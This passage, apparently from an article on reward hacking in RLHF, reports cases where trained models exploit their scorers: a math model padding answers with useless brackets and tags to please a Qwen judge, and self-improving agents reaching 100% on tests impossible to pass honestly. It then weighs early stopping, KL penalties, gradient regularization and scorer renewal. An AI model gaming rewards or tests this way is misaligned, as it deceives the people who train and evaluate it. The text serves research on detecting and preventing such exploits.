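Models can also exploit flaws that nobody planted. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a model was trained on school math problems using scores from 1 to 5 from a small Qwen judge, which was also given the correct answer. Without a safeguard, the judge's score rose sharply while accuracy on test problems peaked early. The model had begun to add useless brackets and formatting tags.

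A test item that is impossible to pass honestly can reveal an exploit even when the text looks normal. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes self-improving agents that scored 100% on six sets of tasks, where clean runs scored between 35.3% and 88.9%. The agents passed a test that was impossible to pass honestly. A question-answering reward could be checked in the same way, using a question that the article doesn't answer. If the score for that question rises during training, the summarizer is exploiting the scorer or inventing an answer.

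The same work shows the risk of tuning a judge to match human labels. A prompt that agreed with those labels on 80% of the 15 cases used to tune it agreed on only 51.9% of the full set of 54.

### Stopping early or renewing the scorer

A flawed scorer can still be useful. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, true quality rose before it fell, so stopping near the peak would have kept most of the benefit. In the health results of Wang and colleagues, the model trained with a bonus for irrelevant words improved less than it could have, but it still scored 44.4, compared with 42.8 for the untrained model. On the instruction test, however, the same type of bonus left the model worse than before training.

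Stopping early requires a way to see when true quality peaks, and the trained scorer can't provide it. The KL penalty doesn't solve this by itself. Gao and colleagues found that true quality depended on how far the model had moved, with or without the penalty, so the penalty worked much like stopping early. They caution that this result may depend on their settings.

Gradient regularization, which penalizes steep gradients during training, may work better than a KL penalty. In the math experiment, both prevented most of the exploitation, but gradient regularization gave better final accuracy. It also made results with a weaker judge as good as those with a stronger judge and no regularization. The method assumes that exploits have steep gradients, so it could push the model toward an exploit that lacks them.

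Renewing the scorer means collecting new labels for the model's current outputs and training the scorer again. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If training covers the same total distance in $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each, then

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k).$$

The peak moves to $k$ times the original distance, and quality at the peak is $k$ times as high, so two stages would double the possible gain. This is a calculation, not an experimental result, and it assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same at every stage. Gao and colleagues expect it to fail once the stages become too short.

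Renewal has some practical support. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate computer interfaces, describes WebRL, which trains its reward model on the agent's current behavior and so reduces the mismatch that exploits depend on. The survey still lists the reliability of judges under long optimization as an open problem. For summaries, renewal would also require people to label each new round of outputs. If they check only for unsupported statements, the new scorer will probably reward omission as much as the old one did.
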